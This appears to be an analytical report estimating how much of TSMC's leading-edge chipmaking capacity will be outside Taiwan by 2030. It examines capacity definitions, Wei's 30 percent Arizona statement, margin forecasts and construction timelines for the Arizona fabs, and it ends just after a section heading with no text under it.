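# How much of TSMC's leading-edge capacity will be outside Taiwan by 2030

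## How a share of leading-edge capacity is measured

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Since 1987 it has made chips designed by other companies, including Apple, Nvidia and AMD, and it sells none under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC reports 534 customers and 12,682 products. It makes nearly all of its newest chips in Taiwan. It also has a factory in Arizona that makes fairly advanced chips, and it is building more factories there and in Japan.

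In April 2025, TSMC said that about 30 percent of its capacity at "2nm and below" would eventually be in Arizona, but it gave no year, so that figure is not a forecast for 2030. Estimates of the share of its leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan by then can easily differ by a factor of two, depending on what is counted.

The location of TSMC's factories matters for AI because the company makes most of the world's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. A war, blockade or severe earthquake that stopped its Taiwanese factories would stop most of that supply. Factories elsewhere would help only if they could make the same kinds of chip in useful numbers.

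### Fabs, wafers and nodes

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines build up the transistors and wiring on each wafer layer by layer, in about 5,000 steps, before it is cut into separate chips. A fab's size is usually measured in wafers per month, the number of 12-inch wafers it can start each month.

Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC's capacity for its 2nm process will be around 90,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. TSMC has not confirmed this figure, which the magazine inferred from earlier press reports. Those reports put capacity for the first version of 3nm at about 60,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023. TSMC expects first-year capacity for 2nm to be 45 percent higher than it was for that process, which gives 87,000. Any error in the 3nm figure would carry over to the 2nm estimate.

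Together, TSMC's fabs could process more than 17 million "12-inch equivalent" wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. Some of its older fabs use 8-inch and 6-inch wafers, which are converted by area, so an 8-inch wafer counts as four-ninths of a 12-inch one. The total doesn't adjust for technology, so a 12-inch wafer of simple power-control chips counts as much as a 12-inch wafer of AI processors.

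Counting fabs is a poor substitute for counting wafers. TSMC's annual report lists four very large "GIGAFAB" sites in Taiwan, while *fab capacity*, a page on its website, lists six, but both give the same figure of 17 million wafers. The industry also divides sites into phases, each roughly equivalent to a fab, and Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, has eight. A headline about "three new fabs" therefore gives very little idea of capacity unless it includes the number of wafers.

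A node is a generation of chip-making process. TSMC's recent nodes are 7nm (N7), 5nm (N5), 3nm (N3) and 2nm (N2), followed by A16 and A14, where the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. A smaller number means a newer process, with faster, denser or less power-hungry transistors. The names were once related to a length on the chip but no longer measure any physical length.

How process nodes are grouped affects the capacity totals. TSMC describes 4nm as an enhanced version of 5nm, and A16 as a process built on 2nm that delivers power through the back of the chip. The company counts 4nm chips under 5nm in its accounts, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, and these include Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 AI processors. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips, so the company's accounts would count its output as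 5nm.

### Capacity, output and revenue

A fab's installed capacity, output and revenue don't always rise and fall together. Installed capacity is what the fab could make with its current equipment, output is what it actually makes, and revenue is what customers pay for that output.

For TSMC as a whole, output is currently close to capacity. S&P Global (2026) put utilisation, meaning output as a share of capacity, at 96.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue is a less reliable guide to either because prices change. That quarter, TSMC shipped 4.8 percent more wafers than analysts had forecast, but the average price per wafer was lower than forecast. Earlier, when quarterly revenue first passed one trillion Taiwan dollars, heise online's *Chip manufacturing* reported that the company was earning more per chip, which lets revenue grow faster than output.

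TSMC's revenue by region does not show where its fabs are, because the company assigns sales mainly by the country where the customer has its headquarters. A chip that Nvidia orders from a fab in Tainan counts as North American revenue. North America accounted for 75 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

Revenue by node is a more tempting measure because TSMC reports it every quarter. The table gives each node's percentage of wafer revenue. The late-2025 figures come from TSMC (2025). The mid-2026 figures come from LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of TSMC's July investor call, and the latest come from 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

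| Node | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | none | 3 | 8 |
| 3nm | 23 | 30 | 33 |
| 5nm, including 4nm | 37 | 33 | 28 |
| 7nm | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| All at 7nm and below | 74 | 77 | 79 |

Total revenue also grew between the second and third quarters of 2026, so revenue from 2nm roughly tripled in three months. This doesn't mean that 2nm capacity tripled, because wafers take months to get through a fab. TSMC's inventory had already risen by seven days in the second quarter, to 87 days, mainly because of 2nm. A good part of the third-quarter jump was presumably such stock reaching customers.

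A ramp is the period, often a year or more, in which a new fab or node climbs from first production to full capacity. Ramps are expensive because the machines cost the same however few good wafers they produce. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in July that the 2nm ramp would take 3 to 4 percentage points off the company's gross margin in the second half of 2026. The margin fell in the third quarter as 2nm shipments rose, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), though other savings kept the drop to 1.3 points.

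A fab that has "started production" may have only a small part of its final capacity. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that its capacity is growing by a factor of 1.8 during 2026. If so, the fab entered 2026, more than a year after its official start, with only a little over half the capacity planned for the end of that year.

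A fab also takes time to reach production after its building is finished. Manufacturing Dive reported in January 2026 that TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab, would install the tools later that year, and expected high-volume manufacturing in the second half of 2027. That is at least a year and a half from finished building to volume production, and output would still have to ramp up after that. A "production" date can also refer to risk production, the trial runs chipmakers do before a process is ready for customers' volume orders. A14, for example, is due to enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

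Capacity at a node can also grow without new buildings. TSMC is converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3nm chips, which is fairly cheap because 3nm reuses 85 to 90 percent of the 5nm tools, according to Tom's Hardware. It is also getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. Counting construction sites would miss both kinds of growth. A conversion in Taiwan lowers the share of 3nm capacity abroad, just as a new Taiwanese fab would.

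### Four shares that people confuse

Someone who says that a certain percentage of "advanced" capacity will be outside Taiwan could mean any of these:

- TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below, which covers the N2 family, A16, A14 and their successors. The 30 percent statement belongs here. In Tom's Hardware's list of sites, all the 2nm fabs now in production are in Taiwan, so today the share abroad is zero.
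- TSMC's capacity at its advanced nodes, which the company defines as 7nm and below. The Arizona 4nm fab counts, so this share is already above zero. Other people draw the line at 5nm or 3nm.
- All of TSMC's capacity, old and new. This brings in its older fabs in China and Washington State and its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes 28nm and 22nm chips for uses far from AI.
- The whole world's advanced capacity, with TSMC's rivals Samsung and Intel included. Forecasts by country, such as those of the market-research firm TrendForce, are usually of this kind.

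An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose TSMC has 200 units of capacity in Taiwan at 2nm, 300 at 3nm to 5nm, and 600 at older nodes. Abroad it has 50, 50 and 100 units in the same categories. Its rivals have 200 units of advanced capacity, all outside Taiwan.

| What goes into the sum (invented figures) | Outside Taiwan | Total | Share outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
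| TSMC at 2nm | 50 | 250 | 20% |
| TSMC at 5nm and below | 100 | 600 | 17% |
| All of TSMC | 200 | 1,300 | 15% |
| The world at 5nm and below | 300 | 800 | 37.5% |

All four percentages describe the same fabs on the same day. The last is nearly double the first, and TSMC has not moved a single machine to bring that about. Whether it is the right one to use depends on whether the rivals' capacity could stand in for TSMC's. A customer cannot simply send a TSMC design to Intel, since a design has to fit the process that will make it, and C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in July that changing supplier takes about five years. (He has an interest in their believing it.)

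TSMC's rivals also sell far less than one might expect from the size of their fabs. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's most advanced fab at about 40,000 wafers per month when full, a sizable fraction of TSMC's 2nm capacity. But even on a generous estimate, Intel's 2025 revenue from processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, as all the newest nodes do, was about a seventeenth of what TSMC earned from its 3nm and 5nm families.

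The share also depends on whether a fab that is still ramping up is counted at its installed or planned capacity. In the invented example, if the 50 units of 2nm capacity abroad are the planned size of a fab that has so far installed 20, the current share is 20 out of 220, or 9 percent. An honest article could report either 9 percent for installed capacity or 20 percent for capacity on completion.

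Growth in Taiwan affects the share abroad just as much. If 50 of TSMC's 250 units of leading-edge capacity are abroad and it adds 250 units of 2nm in Taiwan alone, the share abroad falls from 20 percent to 10. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC aims to increase its 2nm and A16 capacity by 70 percent a year through 2028. At that rate the total would nearly triple in two years, and capacity abroad would have to nearly triple as well to keep its share.

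### The leading edge moves

"Leading edge" usually means TSMC's newest nodes in volume production, and these change every few years. The newest node in TSMC's sales was 3nm in the third quarter of 2025 and 2nm a year later. A14 is due in volume production in 2028, and two extensions of it, A13 and A12, are due in 2029. By 2030, 2nm will be in its sixth year of production and will no longer be TSMC's newest node.

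The 2030 share can therefore be measured with either a fixed or a moving cut-off. A fixed cut-off, such as "2nm and below", includes 2nm fabs however old the process gets, and adds newer nodes as they arrive. A moving cut-off includes only the newest node family at the time, which in 2030 would be A14. If the invented company described earlier has switched 80 of its 200 Taiwanese 2nm units to A14 by 2030, and none of its 50 units abroad, then 20 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below is still outside Taiwan, but none of its A14 capacity is.

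TSMC's record so far suggests that the moving cut-off will give the lower number in practice too, because the company has started new nodes in Taiwan before taking them abroad. Volume production of 4nm began in 2022 and reached Arizona about two years later. Production of 3nm also began in 2022 and is due in Arizona in the second half of 2027, a gap of nearly five years. Tom's Hardware expects A14 to start in Taiwan as well, at Hsinchu and a new site in Taichung.

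Important AI chips are not always made on the newest node. Nvidia built its Blackwell processors on a 4nm process when 3nm was already in volume production, and Wei expects 2nm to be a larger and longer-lasting node than 3nm. A 2nm fab in Arizona could still be making important AI chips in 2030, even though it would no longer be leading-edge under a strict definition. A fixed cut-off at 2nm is therefore better for measuring how much useful capacity is outside Taiwan. A cut-off that moves with each new node is better for tracking whether Taiwan still gets each new process first.

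## What TSMC has said about capacity in Arizona

Wei gave the 30 percent figure on one of TSMC's quarterly earnings calls with investors and analysts, and most of what the company has since said about its American plans comes from later calls.

### The statement of April 2025

Wei said in his prepared remarks, "After completion, around 30% of our 2nm and more advanced capacity will be located ..." (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*).

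"Completion" referred to the plan as it stood that month, which was for six fabs in Phoenix. TSMC had recently added $100 billion to an earlier commitment of $65 billion, and work on the enlarged plan had barely begun. In AllMind's transcript *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, TSMC says its 2025 capital budget of $38 billion to $42 billion included only "a small amount" for the new $100 billion.

TSMC's 30 percent figure covers only "2nm and more advanced" capacity, so it leaves out two of the six Arizona fabs. The first fab makes 4nm and 5nm chips, and the second is for 3nm. The third and fourth are for 2nm and A16, and the fifth and sixth are for later nodes. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC gave no production schedule for the third and fourth, and that the timing of the last two would depend on customer demand. The 30 percent therefore depended on four fabs that TSMC had not started to build,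 and TSMC could delay two of them for years if orders were weak.

Wei's 30 percent is a share of all the capacity TSMC will have at 2nm and below when the Arizona site is complete, including fabs in Taiwan that the company had not yet announced. He did not say how large he expected that total to be.

Wei also spoke only of Arizona. For now this makes little difference, because TSMC's other advanced fab abroad, in Japan, will make 3nm chips and so falls outside the category. If TSMC builds a 2nm fab in another American state, that fab will count towards the share outside Taiwan but not towards Wei's 30 percent.

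The coverage left out most of these conditions. The Tom's Hardware headline says TSMC will build 30 percent of its 2nm and more advanced chips in the United States, and the article's first sentence refers to 30 percent of 2nm "output", but Wei was talking about capacity. The article also says TSMC will build two more fabs to reach 30 percent, although Wei's condition was completion of the whole plan. It suggests that one of those two fabs could be running by early 2029. A reader could easily conclude that 30 percent of 2nm chips will be made in the United States by about 2030, which nobody at TSMC had said. One commenter drew roughly that conclusion, writing that all this would happen by 2030.

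### Land, then another $100 billion

In October 2025, Wei said that TSMC was preparing to move "faster to N2" and more advanced processes in Arizona because of demand for AI chips. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a forum copy of a news report, adds that he signalled expansion beyond the $165 billion. By the next call, in January 2026, TSMC had bought a second piece of land. Tuan and Gorin's *TSMC Sees Strong 2026 on AI Demand, Plans More Overseas Spending* reports that when investors pressed Wei for details of the American expansion, he only pointed to this purchase as a signal that more fabs would follow. The land gives TSMC room for more capacity, but the purchase is very little evidence of how much there will be or when.

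In July 2026, Wei said TSMC would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The money was for "several more" fabs at 2nm and below and for advanced packaging plants, which join processor dies and memory into finished AI chips. He did not say what share of TSMC's capacity would now be in Arizona, and no analyst asked.

They did ask about the number of plants and the schedule. LSEG's transcript has Wei answering Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS:

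- He first said "Many", then that there would probably be "additional four or more fabs".
- Lin asked whether that combined "frontend" and "backend", the industry's terms for chipmaking and packaging. Wei said yes.

A news report of four more 2nm fabs is therefore wrong, or at least goes beyond what he said. If two of the four are packaging plants, only two would make chips. The total could also be more than four, since he said "or more".

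Another analyst, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna, asked whether TSMC would spend the money over three years or five. Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but no "firm schedule", and that progress would depend mostly on the market and customers' demand. He also said TSMC was trying to go as fast as it could in Arizona, Taiwan and Japan.

TSMC looks very unlikely to complete its $265 billion Arizona plan by 2030. Its worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. For 2027, Bloomberg's average of analysts' forecasts is $75 billion, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. If TSMC spent that much every year from 2027 to 2030, the total would be $300 billion. Even if it had already spent the original $65 billion in Arizona by the end of 2026, spending the remaining $200 billion by the end of 2030 would take two-thirds of that total, in years when it also plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan. Spending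 could rise faster, and UBS forecasts $90 billion for 2027, but even at that annual rate Arizona would need more than half.

### Why the 30 percent cannot simply be scaled up

It is tempting to reason that $165 billion bought 30 percent, so $265 billion should buy 48 percent. This goes wrong even if every dollar buys as much capacity as before, because new Arizona fabs also add to the total. Suppose the April 2025 plan meant 100 units of capacity at 2nm and below, 30 of them in Arizona and 70 in Taiwan. With 61 percent more money, Arizona gets 48 units. Its share then depends on what TSMC does in Taiwan:

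| Taiwan's capacity, compared with the old plan | Arizona | Taiwan | Arizona's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | 70 | 41% |
| 61 percent larger | 48 | 113 | 30% |
| Twice as large | 48 | 140 | 26% |

TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown since April 2025. When an analyst asked in July 2026 about the company's earlier projection that 2nm capacity would grow by about 70 percent a year, Wei said the number "now is bigger" and declined to say more.

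A very rough calculation shows how much capacity in Taiwan the old 30 percent figure would imply. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC wants the Arizona site to reach at least 100,000 wafers per month. If the six fabs there were the same size, the four at 2nm and below would account for about 67,000. For that to be 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at those nodes, the total would have to be about 222,000, with 156,000 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware estimates 90,000 for the end of 2026, all of it in Taiwan, and TSMC expects annual capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027. Taiwan alone could then pass 156,000 around the end of 2027 or in 2028, probably before Arizona makes 2nm chips in any quantity. The Arizona fabs may turn out larger than this, since 100,000 is only a minimum.

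The dollars are not comparable either. Part of the new $100 billion will go to packaging plants, which add no wafer capacity, and Wei told analysts in July that TSMC was now buying its tools at inflated prices. But the original $165 billion had to cover the two older fabs, which don't count towards the 30 percent, whereas all the new chipmaking fabs will. The extra money could therefore add more or less than 61 percent to the capacity that counts.

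### Thirteen plants in Taiwan, five or six abroad

On the October 2026 call, Wei said that TSMC had "near 20 fabs" in progress worldwide, according to AlphaSense's summary, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. He said that over the next several years it would build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan and another five or six overseas. 张's Chinese transcript has the same numbers, but Wei's prepared remarks in it include no figure for Arizona's share.

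Other counts are higher. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* puts the worldwide number at nearly 25, as does 张's own summary above the transcript. A month earlier, Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officers, also said 25, according to Taipei Times (2026). He too gave 13 for Taiwan, which would leave 12 abroad, twice as many as in October. The lower count is consistent, since 13 plus five or six comes to "near 20". Hou may have included plants that are nearly finished or that make older kinds of chip, but neither he nor Wei listed the sites.

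Five or six plants out of 18 or 19 is between 28 and 32 percent. That is close to the old 30 percent but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures count different things. The October figure includes packaging plants as well as chipmaking fabs, in both the overseas count and the total. It may also include the 3nm fab in Japan, which doesn't belong in a 2nm share. And it covers only the plants TSMC is adding. All existing 2nm capacity is in Taiwan, so even if 30 percent of new 2nm capacity went abroad, the overseas share of the total would be lower.

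### Texas and Terafab

Wei also confirmed in October that TSMC was looking at sites outside Arizona, including in Texas. Most of TSMC's large American customers want more capacity, and the US government has offered help, according to *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜* (黃, 2026). TSMC has sent teams to evaluate Texas but has not decided to invest there.

TSMC is also in talks about whether it could use some of the capacity at Terafab, a very large chip factory that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas for AI and self-driving computers. Wei said he was open to different forms of cooperation, provided that TSMC ran the fab. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) quotes Musk's post on X from earlier that month, "we will build and run the fab", and reports that he said TSMC would at most sublease part of it. The two positions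 are compatible only if TSMC runs a leased section by itself.

Texas could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but probably not by 2030. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by April 2025, and the company expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, more than two years later. TSMC has not yet chosen a site in Texas. Terafab might save some time if Musk's companies put up the building first, but they and TSMC would have to agree on who runs the fab.

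### What the margin forecast implies

TSMC publishes one forecast that is indirectly related to the size of its overseas fabs. Chips cost more to make abroad, which lowers the company's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after manufacturing costs. In October 2026, Huang said that increasing production at overseas fabs would lower the margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs began to increase production. TSMC expects revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, so 2 points is roughly $3.5 billion.

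The loss depends on how much of TSMC's revenue comes from chips made abroad, and on how much lower the margin on those chips is:

points lost = overseas share of revenue × margin gap between Taiwanese and overseas fabs

TSMC doesn't publish the gap, so the table shows results for several possible values. With a gap of about 70 points, the overseas fabs would only just cover their manufacturing costs.

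| Margin gap | Overseas share of revenue if the loss is 2 points | If the loss is 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 13% | 23% |
| 25 points | 8% | 14% |
| 35 points | 6% | 10% |
| 70 points | 3% | 5% |

If overseas fabs brought in 30 percent of TSMC's revenue and lowered its overall margin by the forecast 3.5 points, their margins would have to be less than 12 points below those of its fabs in Taiwan. That gap seems small for fabs that are still ramping up, so the forecast suggests an overseas share well below 30 percent for the next few years. This share covers revenue from all of TSMC's nodes, though, and the share at 2nm could be higher or lower.

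The margin gap between overseas and Taiwanese fabs is widest early in a production ramp, so several half-empty overseas fabs could reduce TSMC's margin as much as a larger number of full ones. The forecast increase in that reduction, from 2 percentage points to between 3 and 4, therefore does not mean that the overseas share of TSMC's production will double.

The change in the forecast is perhaps more informative than its level. In October 2025, TSMC cut its estimate of that year's loss from 2–3 points to 1–2 points, according to a summary on the investment site Futunn. In July 2026, it was still forecasting 2–3 points for the early stages of the overseas ramp, and by October it expected nearly 2 points for the year. Huang's reasons for the latest figure included cost savings and the company's larger overall size. The second reason has little to do with Arizona doing well, because the same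 overseas costs become a smaller percentage of total sales if TSMC's sales from Taiwan grow quickly.

On the day TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan, it kept its forecast that overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the later stages. That forecast would probably have risen if the new fabs were going to make up a large part of the company within that period. Either most of them will come later, or TSMC expects the rest of its business to grow about as fast.

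### The numbers TSMC keeps to itself

Wei and Huang know TSMC's plans better than anyone outside the company, and the specific dates they have given have recently proved reliable. In April 2025, TSMC said it was trying to start production at the second Arizona fab at least two quarters earlier than its 2028 target, and it now expects to do slightly better than that. Its statements about when a particular fab will start production deserve more weight than those about a share of total future capacity.

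TSMC does not publish its capacity by site and node, so outsiders cannot check the 30 percent figure. In July it also declined to give capital spending figures for 2027 and 2028, saying only that spending over the three years from 2026 would be significantly higher than over the previous three. Part of the reason is surely commercial, since rivals and customers also listen to its earnings calls.

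Governments also pay attention to what TSMC says about capacity. In July, Wei thanked the US federal, state and city governments for their support and announced the $100 billion. In the next paragraph of his remarks, he said that TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and would keep investing there. Because he gave a dollar figure for the US and a number of plants for Taiwan, readers can't calculate each location's share of capacity from his remarks. This may not be deliberate, but it is convenient for TSMC, which has to reassure both governments.

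The plans also depend on demand forecasts that TSMC does not fully trust. Wei told analysts that he adds up what customers say they will need and then reduces the total, because "all the truth together is not a truth". He expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. If it does, TSMC can delay the later Arizona fabs without breaking any public promise, because it has never given a date for completing them.

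## Which Arizona fabs will be producing by 2030

TSMC announces when it breaks ground on an Arizona fab, finishes the building or starts production, and trade newspapers report some of the dates in between. These dates give a fairly good idea of which fabs can be working by 2030, but it is much harder to find out how many wafers each one will make.

The table shows the latest stage that TSMC or the press had reported for each fab by early December 2026. Most of TSMC's own dates come from its Arizona status page, as reported in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

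| Fab | Nodes | Latest reported stage | TSMC's date for volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4nm and 5nm | In production, still adding capacity | Began in Q4 2024 |
| 2 | 3nm | Building finished, tools going in | Q3 2027 |
| 3 | 2nm and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| 4 | 2nm and A16 | Site preparation in July 2026 | None |
| 5 | Beyond A16, probably A14 | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | None |
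| 6 | Beyond A16 | No start reported | None |

### Fabs 1 and 2

*TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the market-intelligence firm Industrial Info, puts fab 1's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers per month, a range too wide to be much use.

The fab's output in 2026 was probably somewhere near the middle of Industrial Info's range, based on a figure from Apple. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that most of the fab's early output was Apple phone processors and AMD processor dies of about 100 square millimetres each. A 12-inch wafer holds roughly 600 chips of that size, so Apple's 100 million would need about 14,000 wafers per month. The true number could be lower, because Apple's total includes watch chips, which may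 be smaller. It could also be higher, because AMD needs wafers too and some chips on every wafer are faulty.

Fab 2 has the firmest date of any fab still to open. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, tool move-in was due in the fourth quarter. In October, Wei told investors that TSMC was moving in and installing the equipment. Volumes in 2027 will be small, but by the end of 2030 the fab will have been producing for more than three years.

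Neither fab counts towards the share at 2nm and below unless TSMC converts it. Conversion is plausible for fab 2, because NIST, the US agency that handled TSMC's subsidy application, listed it for "2 nm (N2) and/or 3 nm (N3)" in its *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024). TSMC now lists the fab for 3nm alone.

A conversion before 2030 looks unlikely, mainly because TSMC is short of 3nm capacity. In October, according to 张, Wei said the company normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but was making an exception for 3nm. Conversion would also be harder than TSMC's switch from 5nm to 3nm in Taiwan, because 2nm uses a new type of transistor.

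### Fabs 3 and 4

The 2nm share therefore depends on fab 3 and the fabs after it. TSMC broke ground on fab 3 in April 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*). Chen expects the next milestone, tool move-in, in September 2027.

Other reports have given earlier dates:

- In January 2026, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) had Wei saying that equipment installation at fab 3 would begin later that year. This is probably a mix-up. Manufacturing Dive's report that month gave the same timing for fab 2, and that is where TSMC is now installing tools.
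- In September 2025, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that fab 3 could start mass production as early as 2027, a claim repeated in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027, Ahead by One Year* (2025). If the tools arrive only in September 2027, that is practically impossible.

Chen's date comes from a single trade newspaper, DigiTimes, and TSMC has not confirmed it. It is compatible with TSMC's own target, which is only "by the end of the decade". AMD's plans also fit a date before 2030. The company intends to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on 2nm in Phoenix, and they are already on sale, according to GeekRadar. AMD would gain little from moving their production to Arizona in 2030, when newer processors will presumably have replaced them. This is weak evidence, though, because AMD has given no date either.

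Fab 4 is about a year behind. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for a permit to build it. By April, it had started initial work, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), and in July Chen described the work as site preparation. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that TSMC was building the shells of both fab 3 and fab 4, but that seems to have been premature for fab 4.

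A lack of orders is unlikely to hold up either fab. Customers have reportedly reserved the capacity of each of the first four fabs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). The report comes from the Taiwanese press and doesn't name fab 4's customers or specify how firm their reservations are.

### Fab 5 and beyond

TSMC broke ground on fab 5 on 4 December 2026 and opened a second campus in Phoenix. The nodes planned for the two campuses now run from 4nm to A14, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

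Waiting for A14 may delay fab 5 more than construction does. Tom's Hardware expects volume production of A14 to start in Taiwan in late 2028. The shortest gap so far between production in Taiwan and in Arizona was two years, for 4nm, and even with the same gap A14 would not reach Arizona until late 2030. TSMC could avoid this delay by starting the fab on 2nm or A16, but it has not said that it will.

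A count for 2030 can leave out the fabs that TSMC added to its plan in July 2026. TSMC has not announced a construction start for any of them, or for fab 6. Before the July announcement, Patel and colleagues reported industry rumours that construction of six fabs beyond the first six would start in 2032. Even if TSMC starts several years earlier, these fabs are very unlikely to be making chips by 2030.

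### From bare ground to full production

Patel and colleagues divide TSMC's construction into three stages. Contractors first build the core and shell (the foundations, steel frame and outer walls). They then install the mechanical and electrical systems, including the cleanroom and the pipes for water, gases and chemicals. Finally, they connect the chipmaking machines to the pipes and power supply, a stage called tool hookup.

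Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* explains that production tools can go in only when the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but the lithography systems, which print the circuit patterns, take much longer. Getting the first group of tools to work together well enough for small-volume production takes months.

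TSMC then has to show that the fab can make good chips consistently, and each customer has to qualify its designs on the new line. According to a Nikkei report summarised in EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after the tools are installed, and longer for the most advanced chips.

Wei's rule of thumb, which he gave in April 2026, is that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to begin mass production. He was answering a question about Musk's Terafab, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), so he had some reason to stress how long it takes. But TSMC's own fabs are not much faster. The table compares the first two Taiwanese 2nm fabs with the first three in Arizona. The Taiwanese construction and tool dates come from SemiWiki. The construction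 dates for Arizona fabs 1 and 2 come from NIST, and the tool date for fab 1 comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*.

| Fab | Construction start | Tool move-in | Volume production | Months from start to tools | Months from tools to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 20 phase 1, Hsinchu (2nm) | Oct 2022 | Mar 2024 | Q4 2025 | 17 | about 20 |
| Fab 22 phase 1, Kaohsiung (2nm) | Oct 2022 | Nov 2024 | Q4 2025 | 25 | about 12 |
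| Arizona fab 1 (4nm) | Apr 2021 | Dec 2022 | Q4 2024 | 20 | about 23 |
| Arizona fab 2 (3nm) | Feb 2022 | Q4 2026 | Q3 2027, planned | about 57 | about 9, planned |
| Arizona fab 3 (2nm and A16) | Apr 2025 | Sept 2027, planned | By end of decade | 29 | not known |

The three fabs already in production took 37 to 43 months from the start of construction, at the quick end of Wei's range. The time they spent in each stage varied more. Fab 20 in Hsinchu got its tools early, but TSMC probably spent part of the next 20 months getting 2nm ready because the process was new. Fab 1 was TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States. Fab 3 may therefore need less time than either of them to start production once its tools arrive, since 2nm will by then have been in volume production for nearly two years. The nine months planned for fab 2 would be faster still, but TSMC hasn't achieved that yet.

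A range of 12 to 24 months from tool move-in to volume production seems reasonable for fabs 3 and 4.

Fab 4's timing also depends on how long the building takes to construct. TrendForce, again citing the Taiwanese press, reports that TSMC has cut its American build time from about three years to between one and a half and two. It isn't clear what stage this build time runs to, but the original three years must extend past tool move-in, because fab 1 received its first tools only 20 months after construction began. If so, fab 4 should be able to go from the start of construction to tool move-in in two years, although fab 3 will take 29 months if Chen's date is right.

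The final step is the ramp to full capacity. In Taiwan, the first version of 3nm apparently took a year or a little more to reach about 60,000 wafers per month. Arizona has been slower. Fab 1 was still adding capacity two years after it started, though this may be partly because TSMC chose to buy tools in batches. The next table again uses 12 to 24 months for this step. It counts fab 4 from July 2026, and its columns are named after the resulting capacity.

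| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from site preparation to tools, fab 4 | 29 | 24 | 20 |
| Months from tools to volume production | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Months from volume production to full capacity | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Fab 3 starts volume production | Sept 2029 | Mar 2029 | Sept 2028 |
| Fab 3 reaches full capacity | Sept 2031 | Sept 2030 | Sept 2029 |
| Fab 4 starts volume production | Dec 2030 | Jan 2030 | Mar 2029 |
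| Fab 4 reaches full capacity | Dec 2032 | July 2031 | Mar 2030 |

Fabs 1 and 2 can be at full capacity well before the end of 2030. Even with a two-year ramp, fab 2 would reach full capacity in the third quarter of 2029. Fab 3 will probably be at or near full capacity by the end of 2030. Fab 4 will more likely be partway through its ramp, and in the low case it will only just have started. Fab 5 will be producing only if TSMC brings A14 to Arizona unusually quickly or starts the fab on an older node.

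The central dates allow for some delay, but not much. Huang told investors in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply, although TSMC had been planning ahead with its suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan.

### How many wafers each fab can make

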